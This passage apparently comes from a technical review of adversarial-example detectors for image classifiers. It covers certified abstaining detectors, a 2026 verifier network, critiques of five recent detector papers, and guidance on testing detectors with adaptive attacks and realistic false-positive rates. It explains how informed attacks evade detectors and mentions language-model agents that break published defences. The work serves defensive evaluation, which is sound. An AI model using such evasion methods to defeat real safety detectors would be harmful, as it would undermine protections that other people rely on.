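The method did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the L∞ attacks used in training, but better against attacks it hadn't been trained on, such as L2 attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 90% before any rejection, compared with 81%.

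Allowing TRADES to reject images apparently helped it little. It scored 56.5%, only slightly higher than its 53.1% on the RobustBench leaderboard, where classifiers must label every image and the perturbation budget is slightly larger. However, the two tests used different attacks.

The theorem also gives no reason to doubt the method's L2 result. Robust accuracy of about 48% at a budget of 2 implies that a classifier with the same robust accuracy exists at a budget of 1.0. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, so 48% at 1.0 would not be an improvement on existing classifiers.

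The 31.6% was not the true worst case, since Yao and colleagues' automated search later found a stronger attack on CIFAR-10. Attacks on the confidence-calibrated network often get stuck. On photographs of house numbers, the best single attack raised its error to 23.6%, while all the attacks together raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%.

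### Detectors with a proof

A certified defence proves that no attack within a given perturbation budget can succeed on a particular image. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) develops one that can reject an image instead of classifying it. The paper argues that detectors need such proofs because adaptive attacks have broken most detectors without them.

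Their network has an extra class, "abstain". Unlike the "adversarial" class that Grosse and colleagues added in 2017, it comes with a guarantee that no attack within the budget can get a wrong label accepted. The guarantee holds for an image if, under every allowed perturbation, either the correct class or "abstain" has a higher logit than every wrong class.

The defender cannot check every possible image, so they compute ranges instead, a method called interval bound propagation. At a budget of 8/255, each colour value lies in a known interval. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every logit. The ranges are wider than necessary because the method ignores that units in the same layer depend on the same pixels. The excess grows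 with every layer, so many safe images fail the test.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained the network on a combination of three losses. The first is the ordinary loss on clean images, and the second is the worst-case loss for the correct label. The third is the smaller of the loss for the correct label and the loss for "abstain", so the network can keep it low by rejecting an attacked image.

Weak attacks can't inflate certified accuracy, so it is a good test of the theorem. Tramèr compared this detector with a certified classifier from 2020. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%. The option to reject images therefore gained the defender almost exactly the factor of two that the theorem allows. Tramèr warns that the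 comparison means less for certified defences, because with unlimited computation anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every possible image. The close match may be partly a coincidence.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, gave the network several "abstain" classes instead of one, so that different classes could catch different kinds of adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, four worked best. With ten, the network left most of them unused and did worse than with one, until the researchers added a penalty for unused classes. They report certified accuracy more than 5% higher than with a single class. A network with one more layer and only one "abstain" class could in theory do the same, but the additional layer widens the intervals, so fewer images can be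 certified.

### A verifier from November 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network to check the predictions of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 93% accuracy. This verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. At each training step, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 looks for an image u that minimises

J_classifier(u, r) − J_verifier(u, y) + 0.05 · G(u, r)

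Here r is a wrong label and y is the correct one. The first term pushes the classifier toward r, and the second pushes the verifier away from y. G is low when the classifier's internal activations resemble those of genuine images of class r, a pattern the paper calls the class's signature. The verifier then learns to give the attacked image its correct label, while the classifier stays unchanged.

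The detector looks up the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. If the classifier outputs "frog" and the verifier assigns "frog" only 10%, the suspicion score is 90%. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images score above it. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.6%.

The tests used targeted attacks designed separately against each detector, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of successful adversarial CIFAR-10 images that each detector accepted.

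| Detector | AUC | Adversarial images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.79 | 57% |
| Verifier trained without signatures | 0.83 | 51% |
| Verifier without adaptive training (one run) | 0.01 | 99.8% |
| Highest class probability | 0.03 | 99% |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | 0.02 | 99% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0.01 | 100% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.03 | 98% |

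Only adaptive training kept the AUC from falling almost to zero. The signatures, the method's main novelty, made detection worse, although they improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

Stopping 43% of attacks is much better than stopping almost none, but many systems couldn't tolerate rejecting one clean image in eighteen. At a 1% false positive rate, the verifier caught only 22% of attacks. It accepted 57% and 58% of attacks from two L∞ methods not used in training, but these results add little support because both methods resemble the training attack. One is APGD, and the other finishes with PGD aimed at the verifier. An untargeted attacker would probably succeed more than 57% of the time.

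The verifier accepted 96% of adversarial images from an L2 attack similar to C&W, but the attack's L2 limit was 3.0, six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that limit allows a change of about 14 levels per colour value. Even with an L2 limit of 2, several adversarially trained classifiers were less than 2% accurate against Stutz and colleagues' attacks. The verifier might do much better at 0.5, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test any L2 limit below 3.0.

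By Tramèr's formula, the classifier and verifier together have a robust accuracy with detection of at least 30% at 8/255. This implies nothing new about classification, because adversarial training alone gave Mądry and colleagues 45.8% at the same budget in 2017, though their model was tested against a weaker attack and had lower clean accuracy. The verifier is an adversarially trained classifier with 85.7% accuracy on clean images. A defender could use its labels and reject nothing, but the paper doesn't report how many attacked images the verifier labels correctly.

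## How should a detector be tested, and do current papers do it?

Most of the detectors that failed their re-tests had previously faced only weak attacks. Testers should therefore put most of their effort into the attack, and check that the attack works before crediting the detector with stopping it.

### Building the attack

The tester first attacks the classifier alone with PGD and C&W, using enough steps that adding more no longer helps. Trying several attack settings is worthwhile even if the attacker is assumed not to know about the detector. For example, feature squeezing stopped most C&W images made at low confidence but almost none made at high confidence.

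The tester then attacks the classifier and the detector's score together, for example by orthogonal gradient descent. This informed attack should succeed at least as often as the ordinary one, because an attacker who knows about a detector can ignore it. If the informed attack succeeds less often, it has a fault.

Carlini and colleagues also recommended in 2019 that authors plot the attack's success rate against the perturbation budget. For a detector, the curve should rise almost to 100% because an attacker with no limit on the change can replace the frog with a genuine photograph of a truck. The classifier will probably label the photograph "truck", and the detector will probably accept it.

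Results in one norm may not carry over to another. A detector that recognises faint noise spread over a whole image may miss a large change to five pixels, so a test needs at least L∞ and L2 attacks, and preferably an L0 attack too. Designers should also release the code and the trained models, so that others can test the original detector instead of a rebuilt copy.

### Checking that the attack worked

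In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues describe six signs that a gradient attack has gone wrong. A program can check for all of them, and each has a usual remedy.

| Sign of failure | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | Use a smooth stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| The loss changes from one run to the next | Average over the randomness (EOT) |
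| The attack found an adversarial image on the way but returned a different one | Keep the best image found |
| The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Take more steps or change the step size |
| The images fool the model used to compute them, but not the real target | Attack the complete system |
| The attack fails even without a budget limit | Choose a different loss |

The third failure is a particular risk with detectors. An attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector may fool both at step 60 but only one of them by step 100. If the program returns only the last image, the tester will record a success for the detector.

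### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most papers test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. A real service would probably receive far more clean ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector flags 95% of adversarial images and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images, it would flag 95 of the 100 adversarial images and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Less than 2% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

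In general, if π is the share of images that are adversarial, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of flagged images that are adversarial is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The next table gives this share for a detector that catches 95% of adversarial images.

| Adversarial images | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
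| One in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

The three detectors look almost equally good on a balanced test set. When attacks are rare, however, the false positive rate matters far more than a few extra points of detection. If 1 in 1,000 images is an attack and the false positive rate is 5%, raising detection from 95% to 100% would increase the share of flagged images that are attacks only from 1.9% to 2.0%. A paper should therefore report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, although many services would need a lower false positive rate.

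Measuring such low rates takes many clean images. Even on the full CIFAR-10 test set, a false positive rate of 0.1% means only ten flagged images. With only 200 clean images, a measured rate of 1% means two flagged images, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%.

### Five detectors from December 2025 to October 2026

*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) uses the intrinsic dimension of gradients to detect attacks. For each image, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's parameters and adds it to a reference set of gradients from clean images. It flags the image if the set's estimated intrinsic dimension moves outside its normal range.

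In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) turn each run of the classifier into a graph. The nodes are the active units or channels, and the edges are the connections between layers, labelled with the classifier's weights. They train a second network to tell whether a graph came from a clean or an adversarial image.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a model trained to match pictures with captions. The detector measures how well an image matches each of a fixed set of general phrases, and how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. It condenses these measurements into 43 numbers, which a small network classifies.

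The other two are the Mahalanobis detector with robust covariance estimates, by Zhang and colleagues, and *USAD*, which tests batches of images.

| Detector | Attacks on the classifier | Attacks on the detector | CIFAR-10 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razmjoo and colleagues | FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W | None | 93–100% caught, with about 20% false positives |
| Ben Hmida and Khan | FGSM, PGD, APGD and three black-box attacks | None | 89–99% caught at 1% false positives |
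| *USAD* | FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack; iterative attacks take 5 steps | PGD, apparently 5 steps; C&W, 200 steps | Batches of 50, at 5% false positives: 100% caught with PGD, 45% with C&W |
| Zhang and colleagues | FGSM, BIM, C&W, DeepFool | None described | As good as or better than older detectors against FGSM and BIM; a colour chart gives the scores |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | PGD, PGD with momentum, C&W, AutoAttack, image warping | PGD, C&W and warping, adapted to the detector | AUC of 0.98 to nearly 1; 0.77–0.82 when the attack targets the detector |

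The results are not directly comparable because the classifiers, attack budgets and false positive rates differ. Two of the five papers report attacks on their own detectors, and detection fell sharply in both. The same happened to the November 2026 verifier.

#### A detector that needs the right answer

Razmjoo and colleagues report some of the highest scores, but their method as described has a serious problem because it uses the image's true label to compute the gradient. A detector in use would not have that label, since the classifier is there to predict it.

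The true label makes detection much easier. In the last layer, the gradient for the weights of class c is

(p_c − y_c) · h

where p_c is the probability of class c, y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and h is the list of activations entering the layer. If the network correctly gives a photograph of a frog a 99% probability of "frog", the factor for the frog class is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. After an attack that leaves "frog" with a probability of 0.5%, the factor is −0.995, about 100 times larger. The detector can therefore recognise a successful attack simply because the prediction disagrees with the right answer. It would probably also flag the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The scores would be meaningful only if the experiments actually used the predicted label, contrary to the description.

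Razmjoo and colleagues set their detector's thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles of 1,000 clean images, so it should reject about one clean image in five. They report the share of adversarial images caught but not the false positive rate. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

Their PGD attack had a budget of 0.01 and a step size of 0.02. Because the step was twice the budget, each step moved every colour value to an edge of its permitted range, and the attack could never reach the values in between. They acknowledge that they focused on attacks that don't adapt to the detector.

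#### Large changes and small samples

Ben Hmida and Khan report their results at a 1% false positive rate, which few papers do. But they allowed changes of up to 0.3 in L∞ (76 brightness levels), nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and describe this as a stress test. Larger changes are harder for a classifier to withstand, but they usually leave clearer traces, which makes the detector's task easier if the attack isn't designed to evade it. A result at 8/255 would be more useful.

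The test for each attack used 200 clean and 200 adversarial images, so the 1% false positive rate means that the detector wrongly flagged two clean images. Ben Hmida and Khan also trained the detector on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box attacks, then did the reverse. They call the results, accuracies of 96.67% to 100%, their strongest evidence. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, where one mistake lowers accuracy by 1.67 points.

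Speed is another difficulty. They measured 16 to 21 seconds to build the graph for one CIFAR-10 image, although an earlier passage in the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds. They recommend the method for investigating incidents afterwards, and list attacks on the detector as future work.

#### Testing images in batches

Unlike the other four, *USAD* compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's activations in the next-to-last layer. One statistic measures how widely the activations spread within each set, and the other measures how each image's activations vary when the detector adds faint random noise 200 times.

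To set the threshold, the detector mixes the incoming images with the reference set and splits them at random 100 times. It then checks whether the original split gives a larger difference than about 95% of the random ones. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% per batch if the incoming images are clean and come from the same source as the reference set. Clean images from a slightly different source cause more false alarms. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original test set, the two statistics flagged 8% and 10% of clean batches when used separately.

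Both statistics respond to patterns that an informed attacker can try to suppress. The first attack on the detector was a version of PGD with a budget of 4/255. The detector still caught 82% of batches of ten adversarial images and every batch of 30 or more. But the attack seems to have taken only five steps, like the other iterative attacks in the paper. Its objective sums the classifier's loss over all the images and subtracts a single detector score, with no weight to balance the two. Earlier re-tests found that this sort of attack often fails for reasons unrelated to the detector.

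The second attack, a 200-step version of C&W, reduced detection to 45% of batches of 50, even though every image in those batches was adversarial. The average L2 change was 0.072, about a seventh of the usual budget of 0.5, so the attacker could have changed the images much more. The same attack completely evaded a recent detector that judges images one at a time, which suggests that judging them in batches helps. But the 45% is a better guide to the detector's strength than the 100% against PGD, and a stronger attack would probably lower it.

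An attacker can also hide a few adversarial images among many clean ones. When ordinary PGD at 8/255 had produced a tenth of the images, the detector flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. When only one image in 100 was adversarial, it flagged 6% to 9% of batches of 100 to 1,000, hardly more than its false alarm rate.

The mathematics explains why larger batches help so little. For a given attack, what matters is roughly η²N, where η is the adversarial share and N is the effective sample size:

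N = nm / (n + m)

Here n is the number of reference images and m is the number in the batch. If η is halved, N must be four times as large. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 images raises N only from 50 to 91, and N can never exceed 100. The defender could raise that limit by using more reference images, which are usually easy to obtain. Tramèr's theorem concerns detectors that judge single images, so it does not rule out a strong batch detector.

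#### Robust to a different threat

Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimates of the averages and covariances remain bounded even when someone corrupts a substantial share of the data used to compute them. That would help if the supposedly clean training images included some bad ones. But an attacker making adversarial examples leaves those data unchanged and searches for an image that the classifier mislabels and whose activations lie close to a class average. The proof doesn't cover this attack, and the experiments compare the detector only under ordinary attacks.

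Even there the results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that the method did worse than the 2018 Mahalanobis detector in harder cases, such as the C&W and DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

#### What an AUC of 0.8 is worth

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested whether their detector can detect attacks it was not trained on. Trained only on PGD images, it had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 against the other four attacks on CIFAR-10. When they adapted three attacks to the detector, the AUC was 0.82 for PGD, 0.79 for C&W and 0.77 for warping.

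If the scores for clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 10% to 16% of these images at a 1% false positive rate. This assumption seems reasonable for this detector. In one experiment with ordinary PGD, the AUC was 0.987. Under the assumption, that AUC implies 93% detection at a 5% false positive rate, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 92.85%.

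They also ran attacks adapted to four older detectors, all of which did worse than their own. Other researchers have already broken some of these older detectors, which makes them useful for judging the attack. Mahalanobis distance kept an AUC of 0.74 against the adapted PGD attack. In the verifier study by the same two researchers, a simplified version of Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.01 against an attack designed for it. The two studies attacked different kinds of classifier, so the gap doesn't prove that the adapted PGD attack was weak. But if an attack can't defeat a detector already known to fail, its failure against a new detector is little evidence that the new one is robust.

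*USAD*, Ben Hmida and Khan and Zhang and colleagues have all released their code, so other researchers can run the missing attacks.

### Does the attacker have to know about the detector?

There is a reasonable case for testing detectors against unaware attackers. An attacker needs a detector's parameters, or a good copy of the detector, to follow its gradient, and a company can keep the parameters secret. Many attackers also lack the skill or have easier ways to get what they want. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that people who evade machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that researchers should pay more attention to what an attack costs. A detector that stops ready-made attack programs could be useful even if an expert can evade it, just as a spam filter is useful even though some spam gets through.

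This is a good reason to report how a detector does against unaware attackers, but it doesn't justify leaving out informed ones. Keeping the detector's parameters secret doesn't keep attackers unaware of it. An attacker whose images keep being rejected will soon suspect a detector and can train a copy, which was almost as useful to the attacker as the original in Carlini and Wagner's tests. One expert can also publish a working attack for everyone else to use. Designers can claim protection only against unskilled attackers if they state that limit next to the detection rate.

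Language-model agents may soon remove much of the skill barrier, if they haven't already. The agent that broke 21% of the real defences in *AutoAdvExBench* in early 2025 also broke 54% of a set of simplified, homework-style ones. Another agent broke 13% of the real defences and 75% of the simplified ones. Real research code was evidently much harder to attack. Agents have become far better at programming since then, so current ones would probably break more. Designers can use the same agents to attack their own detectors before publishing.

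In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that testing in general will become harder because research has moved from small image changes to language models, where the problems are less clearly defined. An attacker can send a chatbot almost any text, so there is no obvious perturbation budget, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. On CIFAR-10, a program can check whether the change is within the budget, whether the label is wrong and whether the detector accepted the image. Rando and colleagues point out that progress has been slow even on this simpler problem, partly because so many evaluations were not rigorous.
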